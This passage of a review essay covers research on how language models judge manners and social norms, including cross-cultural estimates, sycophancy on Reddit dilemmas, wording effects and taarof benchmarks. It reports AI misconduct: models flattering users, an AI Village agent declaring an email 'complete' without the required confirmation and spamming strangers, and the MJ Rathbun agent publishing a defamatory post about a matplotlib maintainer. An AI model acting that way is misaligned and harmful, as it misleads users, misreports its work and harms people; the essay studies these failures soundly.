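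Because these errors run in opposite directions, raising or lowering all the estimates by the same amount wouldn't correct them. The models underestimated concern for purity in most countries, but this is compatible with their better results on vulgarity. A model can roughly identify which societies object most to public kissing and still underestimate how much people everywhere care about purity. The models in the PNAS study are old, and caring about loyalty in general differs from judging a particular guest. But the study covers far more people outside universities than a student survey would, and it finds the same weakness in models' knowledge of other societies.

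### Why the differences get lost

Eriksson and colleagues consider three explanations, which could all be partly right. The models' training data may have included too little about most societies. The models may have the knowledge but fail to use it when answering this kind of question. Or they may use it but convert it badly into numbers.

Bad conversion of judgments into numbers could explain why the estimates lie too close together. It is less likely to explain the low correlations, because stretching all the estimates for a scene equally doesn't change a correlation. A simple check would be to ask a model in which of two countries people would mind an act more, without requesting a number. If the model answered such questions well but still gave both countries nearly the same rating, conversion would be the problem.

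Unused knowledge is harder to detect, because most ways of helping a model also tell it something new. Researchers could show a model survey results for other societies and then ask about Algeria. The results would teach it how the scale works and how much societies vary, but little about Algeria directly. A large improvement would suggest that the model already knew more than its first answers showed. If researchers can inspect a model's internal numerical values, they could also check whether those values distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia better than its answers do. The existing results offer faint evidence of unused knowledge, since the two models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest correlations. But the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers warn against comparing their abilities on this basis.

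Researchers could test for missing text by giving a model written accounts by Algerians of what annoys them on buses and in restaurants. If only such accounts helped, the model had probably lacked the information. The better results on kissing already suggest that information is missing, as does a comparison with the past. Researchers had asked people in 26 of the societies about 120 of the scenes between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues could compare models' estimates of how norms had changed in about twenty years with the measured changes. The correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5, but it fell to −0.08 without the ten scenes about listening to music on headphones. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 0.23 to about zero, and for GPT-5.4 it was near zero with or without those scenes. These models had apparently learned that headphones had become normal, which many people have written about,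 but very little about changes that people have written less about. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with correlations of 0.46 for all the scenes and 0.35 without the headphone scenes.

Some of the error may also come from the survey. People in some societies may avoid the ends of a rating scale, whatever they think of singing on a bus. A model with perfect information about their manners would then still predict their ratings wrongly. Asking people to compare acts, or watching how they react to them, would avoid this problem.

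### Disagreement at home

An average for each society also hides disagreement within it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied cases in which a custom conflicts with a person's preference. In one, a guest in Japan would rather keep her shoes on, although her host's custom is to take them off. In others, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host, and a diner in the United States wants to round up the bill instead of leaving a 15–20% tip.

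The researchers put 63 such scenarios to 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed least when the scenario took place in their own country. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that people notice more variety in their own group and have simpler ideas about others. For example, an Indian participant may know some families that wait for the host and some that don't, while a British participant may only have heard that Indians wait.

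A chatbot that says "in India, people wait for the host" may therefore be giving an outsider's version of the custom. Borah and colleagues tested five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that the models often chose the same option as most people but did poorly at identifying which scenarios people disagreed about. The researchers had the models answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and the correlation between the variation in these answers and the variation in people's answers was at best 0.24. Asking models directly how divided people are might work better, as it did in Dillion and colleagues' study of Americans.

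Models may also match some members of a society better than others. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 everyday rules, and compared their answers with those of 100 American raters. Nine of the models came closest to raters under 30, and eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. With only 100 raters, the groups were small. But if newer models also match young people best, a survey made up mostly of students may overstate how well they match the society as a whole.

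### Whose standard applies?

Even perfect knowledge of both societies wouldn't always settle whether someone behaved badly. Suppose a guest from London leaves a dinner in Accra with a quick goodbye. Her Akan host is offended, but her friends at home would think her goodbye was fine.

A relativist about manners holds that "rude" always means rude by some group's standards, much as "legal" means legal under some country's law. On this view, the exit was rude by the host's standards but not by the guest's, and there is no further fact about whether it was really rude. Relativists can still have a view about which standard a guest should follow. The host's is usually the sensible choice, since the guest is in his home and he is the one she may offend.

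A non-relativist thinks that one standard applies in both places, perhaps that people should show those around them the respect they are owed. Customs determine how to do that, just as driving safely means keeping left in London and right in Accra. On this view, the guest broke a rule she also accepts at home, though she may not have known she was breaking it. The Global Study gives this view some support, because people in very different societies agree about which acts are inconsiderate. But they disagree about how much being inconsiderate matters, and a relativist can say that their standards differ on this point.

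The two views give the same answer in most ordinary cases, because both take the local custom into account. They give different answers when the custom seems unfair, as in the family that takes offence when a woman contradicts her father-in-law. Non-relativists can say that the family is wrong to be offended, but they then have to show that this judgement is more than their own society's standard. If the family's standards decide what is rude, as relativists hold, it is hard to see how a daughter who wants to reform those standards could be right that they are unfair.

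On either view, a chatbot should say whose standard it is using, which Delphi didn't do. An answer such as "your host probably found that rude, because guests there usually ask before they leave" lets the guest decide whether to apologise and correct the chatbot if her host doesn't care about the custom.

The models studied by Borah and colleagues were more lenient, on average, when the guest came from another country. Most hosts would probably also forgive a foreigner more readily than a neighbour, because not knowing the custom is a good excuse. The models' reasons are unclear, and ignorance may not be a good excuse here, since each scenario spells out the custom. The models also allowed more room for personal preference in Western and Latin American settings than in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This might reflect real differences in how strictly people keep to customs, or a stereotype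 about them.

Borah and colleagues included cases in which the host shares the guest's preference, so both would be happy for her to keep her shoes on. She would probably offend no one, and by Foot's test she wouldn't be rude. Most of the models set the custom aside more often in these cases, but Mistral, one of the small open models, still nearly always answered in favor of the custom.

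## Does the verdict depend on who asks and how?

A guest from London and her host in Accra may apply different standards and so disagree about whether she left rudely. But suppose they share the same standards and agree about what happened. The guest asks a chatbot "Was I rude to leave like that?", and the host asks "Was she rude to leave like that?" The two answers should match, but they may not if the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell people what they want to hear. A verdict can also depend on irrelevant details of wording, such as whether the question invites a yes or a no. Tests that change a fact can't detect these faults, so researchers also keep the facts fixed and change the asker, the point of view or the question.

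### A forum that votes on blame

Many of these tests use "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum that also supplied some of Delphi's training data. Readers reply to each post with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Readers also vote on the replies, and the verdict in the highest-scoring reply becomes the official one.

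The forum gives researchers a very large supply of ordinary quarrels. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) used it to study everyday dilemmas rather than dramatic ones. Each post is written by one of the people involved, as messages to chatbots usually are, and comes with a verdict from strangers with no stake in the quarrel. But the verdicts reflect Reddit's largely Western users, and people can be at fault without being rude.

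Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. Each model had to pick one of the five verdicts and explain it in a paragraph. The crowd blamed the other person in 76.4% of cases, so a program that always gave that verdict would match the crowd about three-quarters of the time without reading the posts. The researchers therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

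| Judge | Poster not at fault, other person is | Poster at fault, other person is not | Agreement with the crowd | Agreement with itself when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit crowd | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
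| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 excused and blamed posters about as often as the crowd did, but it often disagreed with the crowd about which posters to blame. The models also agreed little with one another (at best 0.33). Most were much more consistent with themselves, so random variation in their answers explains only part of the disagreement. Llama 2 blamed the poster in four cases out of five, so it was clearly not flattering posters. All seven models are long out of date.

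In one post, a woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asks her to buy emergency contraception because a shop assistant has to unlock it. The woman tells her to do it herself. The top reply blamed the woman, saying this was a terrible moment to teach her sister a lesson. GPT-4 answered that nobody was at fault, and Claude Haiku called the woman "a caring sibling". Most of the models discussed the anxiety but gave little weight to what the sister was trying to buy.

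### Excusing the narrator

Much of the evidence on sycophancy in social verdicts comes from Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 2,000 posts in which the crowd had blamed the poster. The models excused between 18% and 65% of these posters, averaging 42%. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply said that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o excused the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

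*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. It gives the human figure as 0%, but only because the study selected posts that the crowd had condemned. Individual readers must sometimes have disagreed with the crowd, so the gap between a model and a typical person is smaller than 51 points.

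A model that excuses the litterer may be flattering him, or it may just have a laxer standard about litter than Reddit does, in which case it would excuse him whoever asked. To tell which, researchers also have to pose the question from the other side's point of view.

### Both sides of one quarrel

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts in which the crowd had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They gave a model each version as the user's own account and let it answer only whether the user was at fault.

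In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. Gemini excused the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o excused both. A model that blamed the daughter and excused the mother would disagree with Reddit but still pass this test, because it sided with the mother both times.

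On average, the 11 models excused both sides in 48% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and the small Llama 3 model in 68%.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A model that answered at random would excuse both sides in 25% of pairs, and one that blamed every user would score 0%, the best possible score. So a low score is good only if the model also rarely blames both sides. The two permitted answers also don't include "nobody was at fault", so a model that reaches that verdict has to excuse both people. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing quarrels in which the crowd had clearly taken one side.

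The retold stories are another weak point, because 52% of them had lost important details, according to *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026). If the rewriting removes whatever made the mother's remark cruel, a model that excuses her may be right about the story it was given. Restricting the test to faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, excused both sides less often than DeepSeek V3 (49% versus 66%).

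ELEPHANT also scores replies for comforting the user, hedging and accepting the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these scores count warmth as sycophancy, so a reply can pass by being cold. This seems right, since a good friend might say "I can see why you were upset, but you should apologise." The objection doesn't apply to the two-sided test, which counts only verdicts.

### What an excuse does to an apology

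To test whether such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair matters, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after endorsement minus the average after disapproval.

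| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Among participants who had read an endorsement, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the others. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and were more willing to come back for advice after reading them.

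Stanford (2026) suggests that users may miss the flattery because models seldom say outright that the user is right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

The experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people more contrite rather than endorsement making them less so. A neutral reply would have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody outside the quarrel had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right and had little to apologise for. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm, because the crowd had blamed the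 person whose place the participants took.

### The same quarrel in other words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested whether verdicts change when the same narrator's story is told differently. A model rewrote 2,939 posts from early 2025, either as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon or as a story about "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B changed their verdicts in 24.3% of cases after these rewrites. Irrelevant details changed far fewer verdicts, about as many as expected given that the models gave inconsistent verdicts on the unaltered posts 4% to 13% of the time.

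When narrators defended themselves with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the verdict often became harsher. Narrators also got more blame if they mentioned having reacted this way before, but that is arguably a new fact and a fair reason to think worse of them.

Changing the instructions had the largest effect. When the researchers varied only details such as whether the model explained its verdict before or after giving it, the verdicts agreed about two-thirds of the time. This part of the study deliberately included as many unclear cases as clear ones, so agreement is probably higher for typical posts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

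People are sensitive to wording too, so it helps to give people and models the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with the consequences of following it, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People often prefer inaction too (psychologists call this omission bias), but the preference was stronger in the models.

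In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" recommended the opposite. People didn't share this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

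A hypothetical example shows how to measure the second bias. Suppose a guest has overheard her host's husband mocking another guest. A model is asked many times, "Should I tell the host?", and 70% of its answers are no, so 30% recommend telling her. If the question is instead "Should I keep quiet?", 60% of the answers are no, which amounts to recommending that she tell the host. The situation is the same for both questions, so the 30-point difference comes from the wording alone.

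Cheung and colleagues studied decisions about what to do, so it is only a guess that the same bias extends to verdicts on manners. If it does, people could easily mistake it for sycophancy. When a guest asks "Was I rude?", a flattering model and a model that leans towards "no" both give the answer she wants. She can tell them apart by asking "Was it all right to leave like that?" in a new conversation, where the flattering model will say yes and the other will probably say no.

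### An adviser who hears one side

A chatbot can't check a user's story, so one could argue that it may fairly give her the benefit of the doubt, as we usually do when a friend tells us about a quarrel. Suppose a mother and daughter each describe the same quarrel, but only the mother mentions the hour of insults before her remark. Each account may clear the person giving it. The model could then excuse both without contradicting itself, because it would have judged two different sets of facts.

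This is a good reply to some of the two-sided results, especially given how many details the retellings lost. It is much less convincing for the faithful retellings, where the important facts are the same in both versions.

Models excused 51% of the narrators whom Reddit's readers had blamed. Hearing only one side does not justify this, because the readers had also judged from only the facts that the narrators chose to tell. Nor does giving the user the benefit of the doubt explain a bias towards "no" or a verdict that depends on the labels on the options, because neither consistently favours the user.

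Another version of the defence is that strangers are the wrong comparison. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to Science by Shaoshuai Meng, who points out that people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They compared the models with people who had no stake in the quarrel because users often treat AI as a neutral source, but they concede that nobody knows whether the user's friends would judge more like the models.

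A woman whose best friend takes her side knows that the support comes from a friend, but participants in the experiments often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the label, endorsement had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

An adviser can also give the benefit of the doubt openly, for example by saying, "If that's everything that happened, I don't think you were rude, but how would your host tell it?" The guest gets a verdict based on her account and a reminder that the host's account could overturn it.

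### Newer models, and training that helps

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test on 1,000 pairs with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model the stories through both the consumer website and the API, the interface programmers use. Nearly all earlier studies used the API, although most of the public uses the website.

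ChatGPT excused both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek did so less often on its website, in 43% of pairs compared with 82.3% through the API. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since three repeats on the websites gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs. Companies often add their own instructions and other features to their websites, but the study couldn't identify which of these mattered.

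Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's result may partly reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony. This seems doubtful because the same company provides both versions, and the culture would have to affect only one. Whatever the cause, a sycophancy score obtained through the API may be badly wrong for the chatbot a guest consults. Developers have also released stronger models since the ones tested.

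Training may be part of the cause, since developers use human preferences in post-training. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined for ELEPHANT, preferred replies were somewhat more validating and less direct than rejected ones. Telling a model to be less validating didn't work well, because the model tended to remove validation everywhere or hardly at all. Retelling the user's story in the third person slightly reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-4o excused both sides, from 40% to 35%, but didn't help the larger Llama model.

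Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had more success by making models consider the other people involved. In one of their examples, a researcher asks whether it would be all right to have an AI write her reviews of other people's papers. The training works as follows:

1. A copy of the model lists people whom the user's action could affect, such as the authors of the papers, and keeps the most relevant.
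2. The model being trained writes several replies. Some answer the user directly, and others start from another person's point of view.
3. The copy plays each of these people, and the user, and accepts or vetoes each reply.
4. Training then favours replies that everyone accepted over replies that anyone vetoed.

The researcher might be pleased if the AI told her to put her own wellbeing first, but the authors would veto that reply. Everyone might accept a reply in which the AI asks whether she owes it to the authors to read their work.

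After this training, the models excused 34.1% of blamed narrators, down from 75.0%, and excused both sides in 26.6% of pairs, down from 62.9%. Some models also began to answer as if they were the injured party, describing their own hurt feelings, which took another round of training to correct. The main experiments used small models, though the training examples made for one of them also reduced sycophancy in a model four times its size.

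The method saves the work of collecting human verdicts, but it relies on the model's own prediction of what the other people would accept. If a model hasn't learned that an Akan host expects guests to ask before they leave, the host it simulates won't object to a reply that excuses a guest for leaving without asking.

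## Do models follow the norms they can state?

A model asked to write a note, pass a mug or fix some code has to notice that a norm applies, without the cue it would get from a question like "Was that rude?" It could know what an Akan host expects of guests and still write him a thank-you note that cheerfully mentions slipping out early.

People with good manners are sometimes rude because they don't know a custom, misread the situation or don't consider whether the custom applies. Models can fail to follow norms in the same three ways. For example, a guest may leave a dinner without saying goodbye because nobody minds where she comes from, because she thinks her host has gone to bed, or because she is thinking only about catching her last train. Telling her the custom would help only in the first case. In the last, she already knows the custom and the facts, and needed to stop and think.

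### Turning down a free ride

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean exactly what they say. It also involves turning down gifts, playing down compliments and repeating an invitation after someone refuses it.

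*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can take part in such exchanges. Its benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 role-plays. Each sets a scene, gives the model a role and supplies the other person's opening line, and the model has to reply. GPT-4 marked each reply against a written description of the appropriate behaviour. Its marks agreed with human marks on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

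About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. If a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful. A model that refused every drink would get some of the scenes wrong.

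| Who replied | Right when the scene calls for taarof | Right when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They did about as well as the non-Iranians, although each human group had only 11 people. The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look, because a model that took every remark at face value would also score well there.

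Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through a politeness classifier, which rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the replies were right for the setting. "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is polite, but saying it to the taxi driver means accepting a free ride when the driver expected to be paid.

The models did better when the same scenes were written in Persian. On the scenes that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose by 25.2. The two smaller models gained 11 to 13 points. The English prompts had already said that the scene was in Iran, but leaving this out made little difference to the three larger models' scores. These models had apparently learned much of what they needed but didn't use it when the conversation was in English.

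This gain is much clearer than the one Eriksson and colleagues found when they asked for survey estimates in local languages, perhaps because taarof consists largely of set phrases. A model trained on many Persian conversations can produce the usual refusal whether or not it can explain the custom.

Examples and training helped too. When Sadr and colleagues put 12 solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3's score on scenes that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6%. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies raised its score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. The trained model also improved on the other scenes, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything, though this gain was only two more correct replies out of 27. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also marked the test, so the scores may be a little too high.

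Some of the correct replies were based on bad reasoning. GPT-4o behaved appropriately towards women in 43.6% of a set of matched scenes and towards men in 30.9%, although the right behaviour was the same for both. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner and her friend, played by the model, should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although it had not been told that the friend was a man. Several of the non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way.

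TaarofBench doesn't test whether models can describe taarof, so it can't directly compare what they say about the custom with what they do. To make that comparison, researchers could give a model each scene twice, once with a question about what an Iranian would expect and once with a request for a reply. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. Still, two models' scores nearly doubled when the language changed, which is hard to explain if they had never learned the custom.

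### Which mug?

A person in a shared kitchen asks, "Can you pass me a mug?" Three mugs are within reach, one clean and two with old coffee in them. If she is about to have a drink, she wants the clean one. If she is washing up after an event, she probably wants the dirty ones. She doesn't say which because she expects the other person to work it out.

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the object that the speaker meant in 9,000 short scenes of this kind. A program generated these from 51 scenes checked with human participants. The scenes draw on seven norms, such as serving with clean items and not clearing away things that someone is using, and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty plate first.

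GPT-4.1 picked the expected object 57% of the time when given only the description. Its score rose to 59.6% when Abrams and colleagues added a version of the scene in formal logic, and to 99.6% when they also added a list of the norms, so nearly all of the gain came from the list. Across the 12 models tested, the average rose from about 44% to 70.5%.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models don't know implicit norms well but can follow them when told. The better models do seem to follow norms when told, but it's doubtful that they don't know them, at least in the case of the mugs. GPT-4.1 could almost certainly have answered a direct question about whether to serve coffee in a clean mug. More likely, it often failed to connect that norm with the request, or couldn't tell which norm the researchers had in mind.

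People couldn't always tell which object the speaker meant either. In the study used to check the scenes, 210 participants could choose one or more objects. Depending on the norm, between 31% and 65% of answers named only the expected object, and between 8% and 29% left it out. These figures exclude scenes where another object was more popular, which Abrams and colleagues dropped. The list of norms therefore gave GPT-4.1 information about how the researchers wanted ambiguous requests to be understood, as well as a reminder of the norms, so the 43-point gap overstates how often the model failed to apply a norm it could state.

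The test also didn't allow models to ask questions. In 4,000 of the scenes, the request was just "pick it up", and a considerate helper who heard that in a cluttered room would probably ask what to pick up. A model in a real kitchen could ask too, which would often be more polite than guessing, even if the guess was correct.

### A thank-you email to Rob Pike

A wrong answer in these tests affects nobody, but developers also build agents, which are models that can send email, browse websites or publish text, often without a person checking each step. Two incidents from the winter of 2025–26 left unusually good records of what the agents did.

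Incidents become public because somebody was upset, and nobody hears about it when an agent decides not to send an email. So we can't tell from either case how often agents behave badly, or whether newer ones do so less. Each case can show that a particular failure happened outside a laboratory, and a detailed log can sometimes help identify the cause.

The first incident took place in AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents computers, email accounts and a common goal. On 22 December 2025, the organiser Adam Binksmith told ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to his message, which is reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

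The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. It thanked him for four decades of work and for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. Pike posted the email online, condemned the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the planet, and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

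Willison (2025) recovered the agent's log in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. At 18:37 UTC, the agent recorded that it had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email address. It sent the email six minutes later and marked the act "COMPLETE". As proof, it noted that a "Message sent" notice had appeared and that its Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. Then it began looking for the next recipient.

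By the organiser's rule, the act wasn't complete, because Pike hadn't said that he appreciated it. The agent had carefully checked that the email was sent, which was easy to verify, instead of checking whether Pike appreciated it. AI Digest's model-written summary of the week, which may contain mistakes, reports hundreds of emails and mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov complained that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'".

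The agents probably had some idea that people dislike unsolicited bulk email. After Binksmith banned such messages on 26 December, they wrote a guide to kindness based on consent, and GPT-5.1 described kindness that nobody can decline as "just pressure with a smile". But by then two recipients and the organiser had told them what was wrong, so the guide is weak evidence of what they would have said a week earlier. Their first idea after the ban was to offer unrequested code to open-source projects, which Binksmith also had to rule out. They seem to have understood the ban as being about email rather than about bothering strangers.

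Misreading the situation probably played some part. A sincere note from a stranger is usually welcome, and a model trained on human letters would have seen many grateful replies to such notes but far fewer replies to notes from machines. Willison thinks that thanks from an AI system can't feel meaningful, and a note that took no effort lacks much of what people value in being thanked. Binksmith told Willison that the organisers had also expected people to react less negatively than they did.

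The log mostly suggests that the agent didn't stop to judge whether Pike would want the email. The entries Willison published cover the address, the subject line, the buttons and the folder count, but not that question. They are progress notes, so the agent may have considered it without writing it down. But its goal was to perform as many acts as possible, which gave it little reason to pause over any one of them. Asking a question such as "How would this person feel about getting this from an AI?" before each email might have stopped many of them. Willison would go further and require a person to review any unsolicited message before an agent sends it.

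### An attack on a volunteer

Open-source projects often accept code that nobody requested, but their maintainers may object when it comes from a machine. Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make it faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was for human contributors.

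The agent responded by publishing a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice, said he felt threatened by AI and claimed he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom". AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's account, quotes the post at length. Shambaugh also says that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts.

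A second post, *Two Hours of War* by Rathbun (2026), lists the agent's actions under headings such as "Counterattack". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". In another post from the same day, which Longterm Wiki preserves, the agent apologised and wrote that it had "crossed a line".

This agent's own instructions included a rule against such behaviour. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the file that set its personality, which includes "Don't be an asshole." under the heading "The Only Real Rule". The file also describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions and not to stand down or let people intimidate it.

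A person with good judgement could follow all of these instructions by defending the code firmly and leaving Shambaugh's character out of it. But "Don't stand down" may have had more influence on what the model wrote, because it applies directly to a rejected submission, while "Don't be an asshole" doesn't specify which acts are forbidden. It isn't certain that a person chose the words "Don't stand down". In a statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator says he can't tell which model added or changed some of the lines, including that one.

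The agent also misread the rejection. It complained in its log that there was "No technical review", which was true, and inferred that Shambaugh was protecting his ego. In a follow-up, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside so that new programmers could learn by doing it. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have spent making it, so the speed of the agent's code was no reason to make an exception.

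But the misreading explains only why the agent objected. Even if Shambaugh had been unfair, publishing guesses about his insecurities would have been a rude way to respond. The agent could have asked him why the task was reserved, or moved on to another project.

Unlike the email to Pike, the agent's posts attacking Shambaugh were full of evaluative words, such as "hypocrisy", "discrimination" and "gatekeeping". But the agent applied them only to Shambaugh, and didn't judge its own conduct by the same standards until the apology. It had told one side of a quarrel, much as people do on "Am I the Asshole?". Rai and colleagues' finding that models favour confrontation more than people do may also be relevant, though they asked about bystanders rather than someone with a grievance.

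Hearing only one side misled people as well. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, generally where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the original discussion.

The case shows a model choosing to be rude only if the agent acted alone. The operator, who remains anonymous, says that he neither asked for the post nor read it before publication, and that he gave the agent very little guidance, with messages such as "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes him. If the operator did ask for an attack, the case shows instead that a model will carry out a rude request. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites, but they might well agree if asked for an indignant reply to discrimination rather than to defame someone.

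To check whether the model lacked the norm, one could describe the incident to it neutrally, with the names changed, and ask whether the contributor had behaved badly. If it answered yes, it had the norm but hadn't applied it to itself. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because the operator switched between models from several companies and it isn't clear which model wrote the post.

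## Does matching people's verdicts show a grasp of the concept?

If the agent that attacked Shambaugh read a neutral account of what it had done and condemned the behaviour, some philosophers would conclude that it understood what was wrong with the posts. Others would say that it had only learned when people use words such as "rude" and "unfair". They would disagree in the same way about any high score on a test of manners.

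### What it takes to have the concept

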